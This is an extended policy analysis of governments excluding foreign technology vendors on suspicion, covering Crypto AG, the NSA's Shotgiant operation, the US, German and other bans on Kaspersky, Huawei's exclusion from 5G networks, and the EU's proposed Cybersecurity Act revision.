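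The CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought the company as equal partners in June 1970 for about $5.75 million. A law firm in Liechtenstein helped hide their ownership. The rigged machines appeared to encrypt messages properly, but the agencies knew how to decrypt them quickly. Nearly all the staff, including the people who sold the machines, knew nothing about it.

The buyers of Crypto machines included Iran, India, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Argentina, Indonesia and the Vatican, as well as American allies such as Italy, Spain and Turkey. In the 1980s, about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from these machines. The Soviet Union and China never bought them because they suspected that the company had ties to the West.

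Several customers became suspicious too. After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina thought someone had been reading its messages. Crypto sent a mathematician who blamed an older device and assured the Argentines that their main machine was unbreakable, and Argentina kept buying. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto salesman, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months. He could reveal nothing because he didn't know the secret. The affair led to press reports that the machines were rigged. Some governments suspended their contracts, but Iran soon resumed its purchases.

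Germany's intelligence service sold its share of the Swiss encryption company Crypto AG to the CIA in 1993 because it feared exposure. The CIA kept the company until 2018, so the secret ownership, which began in 1970, lasted 48 years. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that the Swiss intelligence service had known about it since 1993.

Anyone who looked up the vendor's home government would have found neutral Switzerland, and reading Swiss law on assistance to intelligence agencies would not have helped either. The Soviet Union and China refused the machines on suspicion alone, and they were right. Their refusal is probably the best historical argument for excluding a vendor without proof of wrongdoing.

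A government can also pay a vendor it doesn't own. In 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had arranged a $10 million contract with RSA, an American security company, under which RSA made a weak random number generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything.

In Russia, where the state licenses security companies and is a major customer, pressure can be less formal. The US Department of Homeland Security noted that Kaspersky needed licences from the FSB and that the FSB could make them conditional on cooperation, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018). The American research organisation CNA (2025) says the Russian state can coerce any of the country's cyber companies but often steers them with contracts and incentives instead. According to an article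 in Lawfare, another Russian vendor, Positive Technologies, sells its services internationally while directly supporting Russian intelligence units. The company's conferences serve as recruiting events for the FSB and military intelligence.

### The NSA operation against Huawei

In March 2014 the New York Times and Der Spiegel reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had broken into Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen in an operation code-named Shotgiant. According to Der Spiegel, the NSA copied a list of more than 1,400 customers, read staff emails and obtained the source code of some products.

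The NSA wanted to know whether Huawei had links to the Chinese military, which would affect its advice on whether to trust the company. It also wanted to learn how to exploit Huawei's equipment so that it could spy on countries that bought it, including some that avoided American products. The published documents do not show whether the NSA found military links or how often it used what it learned against Huawei's customers.

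If the plan worked, the Americans would have gained access, without Huawei's knowledge, to the networks of governments that had bought Huawei equipment to avoid American spying. A foreign intelligence service can secretly break into a vendor from any country, as the Israelis did with Kaspersky.

### Could be compelled, should be excluded

The legal argument for excluding a vendor usually goes like this:

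1. The vendor has deep access to the customer's systems.
2. The vendor's home government can compel the vendor to help it.
3. So the home government could use that access against the customer.
4. So the customer should exclude the vendor.

The first three steps apply to Microsoft and CrowdStrike as much as to Kaspersky. The Internet Governance Project made this objection in 2018, warning that other countries could use the same standard to ban American software. Australia, for example, excluded Huawei from its 5G networks in August 2018, citing the risk of direction by a foreign government. That December, it passed a law that lets it order technology companies to build new ways for it to access data. The law forbids orders that would create a "systemic weakness", but a foreign customer of an Australian vendor would have to trust Australia's interpretation of that phrase.

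One response is to distrust every foreign vendor because its home government could put pressure on it. Chander finds governments in the United States, China and Europe moving towards this position, which he calls "immunity from foreign jurisdiction". France's standard for secure cloud services, for instance, limits investors from outside the EU to 24% of a provider each and 39% combined. Chander thinks the logic is sound but that applying it widely would be costly and would not stop foreign spying. It is also unclear where the distrust should end, since a domestic company with a large business abroad could come under pressure there too.

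A government that wants to exclude some foreign vendors and keep others therefore needs another reason, such as that the vendor's home government is hostile, that its laws do not restrain it, or that it has misused vendors before.

The best argument for treating the American system differently is that it restrains the government, while Russia and China offer foreigners nothing comparable. An American company can fight an order in court, and some have. Congress debates surveillance law in public, and the press reports abuses. A 2022 executive order requires American intelligence gathering to be proportionate and forbids using it to give American companies an advantage. The United States and the other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, have also adopted a declaration that limits government access to data held by companies, including data outside their territory.

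But these restraints mostly protect Americans, and foreign customers are the people Section 702 is meant to target. The EU's highest court ruled in 2020 that American surveillance law did not adequately protect Europeans' data. The executive order was partly a response, but a president can revoke it, and the new complaints process is open only to people from countries the United States has approved, so a hospital in Kenya may not benefit. Legal safeguards also did not prevent the Crypto AG operation or the break-in at Huawei, because neither depended on an order to an American company.

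Past conduct doesn't help the American case much either. Where vendors' products are concerned, there is more public evidence of the United States doing what it accuses Russia and China of planning than of them doing it. But the record is lopsided, because we know about Crypto AG and Shotgiant through American secrets leaked to journalists who were free to publish them. A Russian or Chinese equivalent might have stayed secret.

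Differences in legal restraint matter most for routine requests for data. For sabotage or a wartime cut-off, the home government's hostility probably matters more, because a rule about proportionality is unlikely to stop a government at war. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reasoned this way about Russia in 2022. In a statement quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Biden Administration Considers Imposing Sanctions on Kaspersky Labs*, it pointed out that Russian companies already had to assist the FSB and that the pressure on them might grow during a war.

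If distrust of a vendor depends on its home government being hostile, different countries will distrust different vendors. Estonia has good reason to prefer an American vendor to a Russian one, and Iran has good reason to avoid American vendors. For a country on reasonable terms with Washington, Beijing and Moscow, the laws alone are little help in choosing a vendor. The country has to predict how each government will treat it over the life of the product, and a change of leadership could make that prediction wrong.

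## The American ban on Kaspersky, 2017 to 2024

In 2017 the United States government began removing Kaspersky's software from its own computers, and in 2024 it banned the company from selling the software to any American. Officials never published proof that Kaspersky had misused its access, and they argued throughout that such proof was unnecessary.

### The order to federal agencies

By the spring of 2017, members of Congress were repeatedly bringing up Kaspersky at hearings. In May six heads of intelligence agencies told a Senate committee that they would not be comfortable with its products on their own computers. Eugene Kaspersky wrote to the Department of Homeland Security in July, offering to help with any investigation, and the department replied in August that it would be in touch shortly. The company next heard from the department on 13 September, when Elaine Duke, the acting secretary,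 ordered federal agencies to remove its software, according to the chronology in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. et al v. Department of Homeland Security et al* (2018).

The order, *BOD 17-01*, is on the website of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. It gave agencies 30 days to find Kaspersky products on their systems, 60 to submit a removal plan and 90 to start carrying it out. It did not cover some military and intelligence systems, or Kaspersky code inside other companies' products.

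The law let Duke act against any "known or reasonably suspected" risk to federal systems, a fairly low standard. Her reasons combined antivirus software's deep access to computers, Russian law, Kaspersky's ties to Russian intelligence, the flow of customers' data to servers that staff in Russia could reach, and Russia's record of attacking American government systems. She wrote that these risks existed whether or not anyone had already misused the products, and she did not accuse the company of wrongdoing.

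Fourteen agencies found Kaspersky products on their systems. The federal licences active that September were together worth less than $54,000, or about 0.03% of Kaspersky's yearly American sales, so the order mainly threatened the company's reputation.

Officials had never before used this kind of order against a named company. *Cybersecurity Risk From Kaspersky to TikTok* (Sutherland and Dempsey, 2025) explains that the law did not entitle Kaspersky to a hearing, but the department gave the company's lawyers the same binder of unclassified documents that Duke had seen and let them reply. Sutherland, who later became CISA's first chief counsel, and Dempsey maintain that the government relied on no classified evidence. But the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that Duke had also reviewed classified information and thought it further supported her decision. Although the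 unclassified case may have been enough on its own, outsiders can't tell how much the classified material influenced her.

In November Kaspersky replied that the department was relying on anonymous, uncorroborated sources and that the company posed no more risk than similar firms. Duke confirmed the order on 6 December. A few days later President Trump signed the annual defence act. Section 1634 of the act went further than the order, barring every part of the federal government from using any Kaspersky hardware, software or services from 1 October 2018, with no exception for military systems.

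### The 2018 appeals court ruling

Kaspersky sued over both the order and the act. It mainly argued that Congress had passed a bill of attainder, an unconstitutional law that punishes a particular person or group without a trial. The US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit rejected this argument on 30 November 2018. American courts distinguish a punishment from an ordinary burden mainly by asking whether the burden is so disproportionate to the law's stated purpose that the purpose looks like a pretext. The purpose here was to protect federal computers, and the judges found the ban "prophylactic, not punitive".

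The company had suggested several milder options. One was to give the ban an expiry date, which the judges thought would protect federal systems less well. Another was to let officials bar Kaspersky from new contracts under the normal purchasing rules, but agencies could then have kept the software they already had. Kaspersky also asked why Congress had not written a general rule for every security company with servers or business in Russia. The judges answered that Congress could deal with the most urgent threat first. They dismissed the challenge to Duke's order because cancelling it would have changed nothing while the act was in force.

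The court used the record of the hearings to establish what Congress had heard, without deciding whether the witnesses were right or whether Kaspersky was dangerous. It described the ban as "a customer's decision to take its business elsewhere" and stressed that everyone outside the federal government could still buy Kaspersky's products.

The 2024 ban stopped other Americans from buying Kaspersky's software. A government can reasonably drop a supplier on suspicion, as any customer can, but it arguably needs a better reason to override millions of other customers. The 2018 ruling doesn't settle whether it had one. American courts might well have deferred to the government anyway. Sutherland and Dempsey point out that in 2022 the appeals court behind the 2018 ruling let regulators shut a Chinese-controlled telecoms company out of the American market.

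### The legal test in 2024

The Commerce Department took its power to ban private sales from an executive order that President Trump issued in 2019. The technology must come from someone whom a "foreign adversary" owns, controls or can direct, or who is subject to its jurisdiction. American regulations list Russia as one. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024), from the part of the department that ran the case, the transaction must then pose at least one of these:

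1. an undue risk of sabotage or subversion of information technology in the United States
2. an undue risk of catastrophic effects on American critical infrastructure or the digital economy
3. some other unacceptable risk to national security or to the safety of Americans.

None of these requires proof of past misuse. Covington's *Commerce Department Issues First Final Determination and Prohibition Under the ICTS Rule* (2024), a law firm's summary, adds that officials must consider whether the threat is persistent, the kind of vulnerability and whether mitigation would be enough.

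The case took almost three years. The Justice Department referred Kaspersky to the Commerce Department in August 2021, Commerce issued a subpoena the following May, and the company received a preliminary decision in October 2023. Kaspersky responded in January 2024 with arguments and proposed mitigations. On 20 June, Commerce announced its Final Determination, the first under these powers. Kaspersky had to stop making new agreements with American customers on 20 July. On 29 September, it had to stop sending them updates and running its cloud service, KSN, for them, and other companies had to stop reselling its software or building it into their own products.

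People who kept using the software faced no penalty, though the department warned that they did so at their own risk. Anyone who deliberately broke the ban could face a fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison.

On the day of the announcement, the Bureau also put two Russian Kaspersky companies and a British one on the Entity List, which restricts exports to them, for "cooperation with Russian military and intelligence authorities". Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *First Ban on Company Sales over Technology Risks* reports that the Treasury imposed sanctions on 12 Kaspersky executives a day later. In the Entity List announcement, the Bureau accused Kaspersky of something it had done, while the Final Determination is about what could happen. The Bureau gave no examples of the cooperation, so outsiders have little basis for assessing the accusation.

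### Three findings and the mitigations Kaspersky offered

The U.S. Department of Commerce based its decision on Russian jurisdiction over Kaspersky, the company's access to sensitive data, and its ability to install malware or withhold updates. Kaspersky proposed mitigations for each of these, and the department rejected them.

Kaspersky's founder and majority owner lives in Russia, a Russian company holds its intellectual property, and much of its development takes place there. By the department's account, Kaspersky did not dispute that it was subject to Russian jurisdiction and had to comply with FSB requests, although it had earlier told the public that it was not obliged to cooperate. It offered to change the operations and staffing of its American business, but the department replied that employees abroad, including in Russia, would still have technical access to the systems behind the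 product, and that Russia could still give them orders.

**Sensitive data.** The department was concerned that Kaspersky could change its search rules daily and use them to look for valuable files, or alter the software to send data to Russia. It added that customers might not know they had the software if another company had built it into a product under its own name. Kaspersky answered that its staff in Russia could see only aggregated data or data they could not link to a particular person. The department was not persuaded, because the company's leaders could change these internal policies at will. The licence terms also allowed the software to collect device identifiers and locations, which could reveal who a user was. One phone product could operate the camera to help find a lost device.

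The department's claim that antivirus software "necessarily" runs in the kernel was too strong even in 2024, but that makes little difference to the argument.

Kaspersky proposed technical and operational measures to protect the data. The department found that none would be "completely effective", partly because the company wrote most of its code outside the United States and could leave weaknesses in it.

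Kaspersky described its existing safeguards against malicious code and offered to add more. The department concluded that these measures would not stop the company from withholding detection rules or telling Russian hackers which machines were vulnerable.

The detailed reasoning is in an appendix, which the department kept confidential because it contains business information. Kaspersky later described its offer in Kaspersky's *A shield of trust*, a post by Eugene Kaspersky about a month after the ban. It included:

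- storing and processing American data locally, or in a closely allied country, with controls to keep out employees from elsewhere
- hiring local analysts to study that data and write detection rules
- having an outside reviewer check what data the company received
- having a reviewer who answered to a local regulator check new code and updates, with the power to block them before they reached customers.

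The reviewer could also have compiled the software independently, checked that it matched what Kaspersky shipped, and digitally signed each approved update.

Eugene Kaspersky complained that the department had "simply ignored" this proposal. The department says it considered the measures separately and together, but nobody else can judge how carefully it did so without the appendix.

The blocking review was probably the best part of the offer. It would have made a crude malicious update very difficult to send, if the reviewer could keep up with the flow of new rules. But it would not have helped when a rule was never written, and the reviewer might have missed a weakness that an engineer had disguised as a mistake. Local analysts could have written some of the missing rules, though they would still have relied on Kaspersky's worldwide research for threats first seen elsewhere.

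The phrase "completely effective" is harder to defend, since no security measure meets that standard for any vendor. The department needed to decide whether the remaining risk was tolerable, and the published text does not clearly show how it did so. Lawfare notes that American officials have often found mitigation inadequate when the risk comes from an adversary, and discusses another case, a proposal to let an American partner review the source code of TikTok's Chinese owner.

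### Good protection and national security

The department wrote that even if Kaspersky's antivirus products improved customers' security, "this does not necessarily, in the aggregate, increase national security", and it did not argue that the products were bad.

For a dentist in Ohio, Kaspersky may be a sensible choice of antivirus if it is good at stopping criminals, who attack small businesses every day. Russian intelligence probably has no interest in the dentist's computers. But if a million Americans make the same choice, one company in Moscow has deep access to a million machines, and Russia could use many of them at once in a crisis. Some would belong to power companies or offer a way into a hospital's network. The dentist has no reason to consider this. A better product makes the problem worse because it attracts more customers.

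This shows that good protection doesn't settle whether a product should be banned, but it doesn't show that the ban made the country safer. To show that, the department would have had to weigh the everyday protection that customers lost against a small chance of something much worse, and its published text doesn't do this. Kaspersky predicted that criminals would benefit most from the ban. The loss of protection was probably small, because Americans could choose from many other antivirus products. The decision would have been much harder if Kaspersky had been the only company able to stop a common kind of attack.

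### The exemption for information

Under the 2024 ban, Kaspersky can still sell threat intelligence, security training, and consulting and advisory services in the United States, as long as they are "purely informational or educational in nature". Duke's 2017 order also exempted threat intelligence and training. CISA's page on that order now wrongly describes the 2024 ban as "without exception".

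The department did not explain the exemption further, but its findings suggest the reason was that a report on a group of hackers does not run on the customer's computers, so it can't read files, send telemetry or receive updates. Readers can also compare it with other companies' research before acting on it. Kaspersky could still mislead them, for instance by leaving out what it knows about Russian hackers, but that would do far less damage than a harmful update.

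Consulting is harder to classify. The exempt services include incident response, in which experts help the victim of an attack. The work is informational if they only give advice, but they often need to examine the victim's systems, which may give them as much access as the antivirus had. The limit of the exemption therefore has to depend on what the consultants do, whatever the service is called.

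A government can use the same approach with any distrusted supplier that has valuable expertise, by buying its knowledge and keeping its software out.

### What could have cleared Kaspersky

Kaspersky (2024) objected that the department had acted on "theoretical concerns" and had not properly evaluated its products. The appeals court had rejected a similar complaint in 2018. The judges wrote that Congress did not have to "wait patiently for those threats to cause empirically provable consequences", and that a modest chance of a very serious intrusion was enough to justify acting.

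This is a reasonable answer, since a government that waits for proof may get it too late. But the same reasoning makes most of the evidence Kaspersky could offer, such as a clean record or a successful inspection, nearly useless. The department's case depended on where Kaspersky's people worked and who could give them orders, which testing the software can't change.

Kaspersky already processed threat data from North American users on Swiss servers, but it kept its headquarters and much of its development in Russia. In the 2018 case, it had argued that Congress could have allowed its products on condition that it stopped operating in Russia. The judges thought this would only replace one burden with another. The company could probably have cleared itself of suspicion only by ceasing to be a Russian company, which would have meant moving its engineers and intellectual property abroad and perhaps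 finding a new owner. Even then, officials might have worried about employees with families in Moscow.

That is hard on a company that may have done nothing wrong, but it follows from any test based on who could direct a vendor.

### Germany, Canada and Australia

Germany has come closest to testing whether years of good conduct can change a government's mind. Its cyber security agency, the BSI, warned the public against Kaspersky's antivirus on 15 March 2022, when the company had roughly 10% of the German market. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2022) noted that the BSI had no proof of a concrete threat. The warning was not binding, and customers who followed it had to bear the cost themselves. Haar reports in *Ruling* that a Munich court rejected one customer's claim because an official warning does not make software defective.

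Kaspersky's German subsidiary lost urgent proceedings in an administrative court in Cologne on 1 April 2022 and on appeal in Münster on 28 April. That June, Germany's constitutional court turned down a further complaint because the company had not yet gone through a full case (Bundesverfassungsgericht, *Nichtannahmebeschluss*, 2022). The judges emphasised that the lower courts had not decided the main question and that the facts about the software's security still had to be established.

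By early 2026, Kaspersky had not started a full case and was instead trying to persuade the BSI to remove its warning. German law now requires the agency to remove a warning after six months unless there are still sufficient indications of danger. Michels, who handles Kaspersky's public affairs in Europe, wrote to the BSI in January 2026 and later forwarded the letters to parliament. In the letters, which appear in *Kaspersky-Warnung*, Michels argued for the company that nothing had happened in almost four years to confirm the agency's fears, and cited new audits and an Austrian study in which Kaspersky met or beat the industry benchmark on 57 of 60 criteria.

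Michels quoted minutes of a BSI meeting on 8 December 2025, which Kaspersky had obtained under freedom of information law. One official argued that withdrawing the warning would raise doubts for no reason, and that the facts had not changed. According to Michels, the department responsible for the warning had proposed removing it, but the agency's leaders kept it. An interested party chose these extracts, but they suggest that some officials worried about how a reversal would look, which is not a good reason to keep a warning.

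The BSI told heise online, a German technology news site, that its original reasons still applied. It had warned in 2022 that Russia could force Kaspersky to cooperate or misuse its software. Four years without known misuse do not show that Russia has lost that power, but they are slightly better evidence than the same record in peacetime, because Russia had a strong motive to use such access against Ukraine's supporters during the war.

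Spain seems to have reached a different conclusion. Michels says the country's national cryptology centre lists Kaspersky's endpoint products in the "high" security category of its official catalogue.

Unlike Germany, Canada and Australia made their measures compulsory, but only for government. In October 2023 Canada removed Kaspersky's applications and the Chinese messaging app WeChat from official mobile devices and blocked new downloads of both. It said it had no evidence that anyone had compromised government information. In February 2025 Australia's Department of Home Affairs told federal government bodies to remove Kaspersky's products from all their systems by 1 April, citing the risk of espionage, sabotage and foreign interference. The department also wanted to send a signal to critical infrastructure operators and other governments in Australia.

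| Measure | Who had to act | Basis | Court test |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order and act, 2017 | Federal agencies | Possible misuse | Appeals court upheld the act in 2018 |
| German warning, 2022 | Nobody, though the BSI advised replacement | Possible misuse | BSI won urgent proceedings; no full case by early 2026 |
| Canadian ban, 2023 | Government, on mobile devices | Possible misuse | None known |
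| US Final Determination, 2024 | Kaspersky and its resellers | Possible misuse | None known |
| Australian ban, 2025 | Federal government bodies | Possible misuse | None known |

All these governments acted on what could happen, but only the United States stopped private customers from buying Kaspersky's software. Germany left the decision to customers. This respects their judgement but does less to reduce the national risk, because a dentist in Bavaria, like one in Ohio, may see no reason to switch.

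### Kaspersky's business since the ban

At the time of the ban, Kaspersky had more than 400 million users and 270,000 corporate clients worldwide, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. TechRadar's *Kaspersky offered third-party review of code before ban from US markets* reports that the United States brought in just under 10% of the company's revenue in 2023. Kaspersky's worldwide sales bookings grew by 11% that year. Losing the American market therefore hurt the company but did not put it out of business. It began closing its American business in July 2024, two months before the switch to UltraAV.

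In Germany, Kaspersky says the warning has cost the company and its partners high hundreds of millions, presumably of euros. This figure calls for some caution because the constitutional court noted in 2022 that the company's numbers for lost sales differed considerably from those it had given the lower courts for the same date, and that it had not explained why. Michels also claims that several organisations suffered ransomware attacks after they switched from Kaspersky to other vendors. Without knowing how often customers who stayed with Kaspersky were hit, nobody can tell whether switching made any difference.

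## The exclusion of Huawei from 5G networks

Mobile networks are much harder to replace than antivirus software, and operators had only three large suppliers to choose from: Huawei, Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland. Several governments therefore first considered whether they could limit Huawei to the less sensitive parts of a 5G network.

### The core and the radio access network

A mobile network has two main parts. The radio access network consists of the antennas and base stations that exchange signals with phones. The core is a much smaller set of computers, usually in a few guarded buildings, that checks each subscriber's identity, tracks the phone's location, and routes calls and data. It also holds copies of the secret keys in subscribers' SIM cards, and police wiretaps usually run through it.

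A supplier with access to the core of a mobile network can reach almost every subscriber. In 2010 the Dutch operator KPN commissioned the consultancy Capgemini to study the risks of using Huawei in its mobile network. In its report, which the newspaper de Volkskrant obtained in 2021, Capgemini warned that Huawei's staff, including some in China, could have listened to any of KPN's mobile customers and seen which numbers the police were tapping. Capgemini did not establish that anyone had done so, and KPN said that no supplier had ever had uncontrolled access.

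A base station gives its supplier less access than the core does. Phones encrypt their traffic over the air, but the base station decrypts it before passing it on, so a malicious base station could copy anything that a phone's apps had not encrypted themselves. However, the base station receives only temporary keys from the core, never a subscriber's permanent key, and it covers only a small area.

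An operator controls its thousands of base stations through management software that usually comes from the company that supplied the stations. Someone who controlled this software could shut down the radio network across a whole country, and phones would stop working even if the core network was secure. Keeping a supplier out of the core network therefore does a lot to prevent spying but much less to prevent sabotage.

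5G also makes it harder to separate the core from the radio network. An operator can move some core functions from its central buildings to servers near the base stations to reduce delays, for example for factory machines. These functions are software, and many run on ordinary computers. One view was that an operator could still buy this software from a trusted supplier and protect it wherever it ran. The other was that placing radio equipment and sensitive functions together at many sites would give an attacker in one more ways into the other.

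### Australia's decision in 2018

On 23 August 2018 the Australian government told operators that using suppliers likely to be subject to "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government" might break their legal duty to protect their networks. It said it had found no combination of technical controls that would reduce the risk enough. The government didn't name any company, but Huawei announced the same day that the government had excluded it and ZTE, a smaller Chinese supplier.

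That October, Mike Burgess, who ran the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, said that "the distinction between core and edge collapses in 5G networks". A threat anywhere in the network would therefore threaten all of it.

Simeon Gilding, who led the agency's intelligence and offensive cyber work until the end of 2019, later described how his colleagues had studied the problem as attackers. They imagined that they could give orders to a 5G supplier, then wrote pages of security measures to stop themselves, but none was good enough. They concluded that they could do a great deal undetected, and that by the time anyone noticed, the victim would have spent too much on the equipment to remove it.

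The agency's conclusion is fairly good evidence, because the people who reached it break into networks for a living. But the agency published none of the details, and it asked only whether a determined state could succeed at all. Few security measures would stop such a state, whichever supplier is used, so the result depends on believing that China might one day want to try. Malcolm Turnbull, the prime minister at the time, accepted this, arguing in a 2019 speech that a state needs years to build a capability but its intentions can change very quickly.

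### Britain's two decisions in 2020

Britain shared intelligence with Australia and had examined Huawei's equipment more closely than anyone else, but at first it reached a different conclusion. On 28 January 2020 it decided to exclude high-risk suppliers from the core of 5G networks, from networks vital to safety, and from places such as nuclear sites and military bases. Elsewhere, Huawei could supply up to 35% of an operator's 5G radio network.

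The National Cyber Security Centre, which advised the government, defined the core by function, so Huawei could not supply a core function even if it moved to a server near a base station. The cap dealt with the risk of sabotage, because most of the network would keep working if Huawei's base stations failed. The centre also worried about depending on only two suppliers, since a serious flaw in one of them could then affect half the country. British inspectors had found poor engineering in Huawei's software, but the centre thought it could manage this.

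Huawei designed many of its own chips, and factories in Taiwan and elsewhere made them with American software and machinery. On 15 May 2020 the United States changed its rules so that those factories needed an American licence to make chips to Huawei's designs. Huawei could no longer rely on the parts that British inspectors knew, and would have to redesign its products around whatever other chips it could get.

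The centre reviewed its advice and concluded that it could no longer be confident of managing the risk. On 14 July the government reversed its decision. Operators had to stop buying new Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December 2020 and had until the end of 2027 to remove what they already had.

Over those six months, the centre came to expect that it would know much less about Huawei's equipment. This was a coherent reason to exclude Huawei, and it would have applied to a supplier from a friendly country too. Britain had learned nothing new about China's intentions or Huawei's conduct. The United States, which had been pressing Britain to exclude Huawei, had therefore caused the technical problem that justified doing so.

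Political pressure was growing at the same time. In March, 38 Conservative members of parliament had voted against their own government over Huawei. On the day of the July announcement, President Trump took credit for persuading countries to drop the company. Vince Cable, a former business secretary, later said that Britain had imposed the ban "because the Americans told us we should do it", though he had left office in 2015 and took no part in the decision. The seven-year deadline is consistent with either political pressure or concern about future updates and spare parts, but a government that expected an imminent attack would probably not have waited that long.

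### American removal and its funding

The largest American operators had never bought much from Huawei, partly because of government pressure. Small rural operators bought its equipment because it was cheap, and some of their networks covered the land around nuclear missile bases. In 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying Huawei and ZTE equipment, and in March 2020 it ordered the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, to pay small operators to remove the equipment they already had from the two companies.

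Congress provided $1.9 billion. The operators applied for about $5.6 billion, of which the FCC accepted $4.98 billion as reasonable, leaving a gap of $3.08 billion. From 2022, most operators could claim only about 40 cents for each dollar they needed. Some put off the work, and others warned that they might have to shut down parts of their networks, including networks that were the only ones in their districts. In December 2024, Congress let the FCC borrow the $3.08 billion and repay it by auctioning radio frequencies.

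Much of the Huawei equipment in American networks stayed in use for more than four years after Congress called it a threat to national security, because nobody had paid to replace it. The United States was removing Huawei from a small part of its national network, while Germany relied on the company for more than half of the equipment in some of its largest networks.

### Germany's deadlines

In July 2024 Germany's three established mobile operators, Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica, signed contracts with the German government to remove Huawei and ZTE components from their 5G cores by the end of 2026. By the end of 2029 they must also replace the Chinese software that manages critical functions in their radio and transport networks, but the antennas and base stations can stay.

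The first deadline, now weeks away, required little change from operators. Vodafone had announced in early 2020 that it would remove Huawei from its European core networks within five years, and Telefónica's German business chose Ericsson for its 5G core that summer. Deutsche Telekom had said that its 5G core contained no Chinese parts.

The radio networks have changed much less. A research note by Strand Consult, a Danish consultancy and long-standing critic of Huawei, *European Commission's Proposal Wants to Secure Telecom and 17 Other Critical Industries*, puts Huawei's share of these networks at 58% for Deutsche Telekom in Germany and 53% for Vodafone at about the start of 2026. These shares don't breach the contracts, which cover only the management software.

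Germany's approach should make it harder to shut down all the base stations at once. But Huawei would still write the software inside them and supply its updates, and an update can stop a base station without using the management system. The German government did not publish the contracts, so outsiders cannot check how they deal with this. Chancellor Friedrich Merz wants to go further and keep all Chinese components out of German 6G networks, according to heise online's *Digital Sovereignty*.

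### From the EU toolbox to the Cybersecurity Act

The EU published its 5G guidance, known as the toolbox, on 29 January 2020, a day after Britain's first decision. The voluntary toolbox advised member states to assess each supplier's risk, including the influence of its home government, and to keep high-risk suppliers out of the most sensitive parts of the network. By June 2023 only 10 of the 27 members had used their powers to restrict or exclude such suppliers. That month the European Commission, the EU's executive, said countries were justified in restricting Huawei and ZTE, but it could not require other members to do the same.

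Strand Consult estimates that about 60 of the EU's roughly 100 mobile networks contain no equipment from high-risk suppliers, while about 30 get between 35% and 100% of their radio equipment from them. The toolbox and operators' own decisions therefore produced two quite different groups of countries, and a phone call between them, such as one from Denmark to Germany, may pass through both kinds of network.

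On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the guidance with binding rules in a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act known as CSA2. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) describes high-risk suppliers as those established in, or controlled from, countries that pose cybersecurity concerns. The Commission had considered writing the toolbox into law for 5G alone, but chose a framework that could cover all 18 sectors the EU treats as critical, from energy to food. It argues in its *Cybersecurity package questions answers* that supply-chain security now depends on who supplies a product and whether a foreign state could interfere, as well as on whether the product is technically secure.

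Access Partnership's *Protecting the ICT Supply Chain* (2026), a guide by a policy consultancy, explains how the proposed system would work:

1. The Commission or at least three member states ask for a joint risk assessment, which must be finished within six months.
2. The Commission decides whether a country poses a "serious and structural non-technical risk" to the EU's supply chains.
3. The Commission identifies the key assets in each sector, such as those that perform sensitive functions or come from very few suppliers.
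4. It can then forbid certain operators to use high-risk suppliers' components in those assets.
5. It lists the suppliers after checking where they are based and who owns and controls them, and after giving each a chance to reply.

Under the draft, a country can be named for its laws as well as its behaviour. Inside Privacy's *European Commission proposes Cybersecurity Act 2* mentions rules that make companies report software flaws to the authorities early, a lack of effective judicial or democratic oversight, and credible signs of cyberattacks from the country. China's 48-hour reporting rule closely fits the first ground. The draft also defines control broadly. According to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026), control includes decisive influence through intermediate companies, and a supplier with executive management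 in the named country would count as controlled from there.

A listed supplier would lose access to EU funding, public contracts and security certificates. It could apply for an exemption, and the Commission would have nine months to decide. The supplier would have to show that it had prevented foreign interference, which Huawei would probably struggle to do, as Kaspersky did in the United States.

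Once the list was published, mobile operators would have 36 months to remove the suppliers' components from their key assets. The Commission would set deadlines for fixed and satellite networks later. Fines could reach 7% of an operator's worldwide annual turnover.

The draft names no country, though most observers thought it was aimed at China. In February, Access Partnership saw no evidence that the EU would name the United States. But it pointed out that the draft mentions cloud services, space and semiconductors as areas where such risks may exist, and American companies dominate all three.

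### The member states' objections

Many governments did not want the Commission to make these decisions. The Commission based the proposal on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, arguing that different national rules on suppliers create barriers to trade and leave gaps in security. National security, however, is the responsibility of the member states. A Spanish official warned early on that parts of the draft could encroach on national powers, and Czech officials agreed.

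*EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States' Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Jones Day, reports that by May several states had asked the legal service of the Council, where their governments meet, to examine whether the EU had the power to act. They also wanted more detail on how the Commission would identify suppliers. The firm thinks Advocate General Ćapeta's opinion in *Elisa Eesti*, a case at the EU's highest court about an Estonian operator's Huawei equipment, supports their doubts. Ćapeta, an adviser to the court, took the view that the EU cannot decide what a member state needs for its security, but such opinions do not bind the judges.

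In July, *EU govts want revised cybersecurity supply-chain rules to give them more control* (Tar, 2026) described a document in which many governments asked for a bigger say in naming countries and suppliers. They have also sought more time. A text seen by Reuters and summarised in Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers* would let the 36-month limit vary with the level of risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives.

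Operators have also lobbied hard. In October the chief executives of 17 European telecoms companies warned that removal could use up the money for building 5G and 6G networks and disrupt services, according to *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. In November Deutsche Telekom called on the German government to resist the act, according to Seyfferth's *Telekom fordert Widerstand gegen den Cyber Security Act* (2026).

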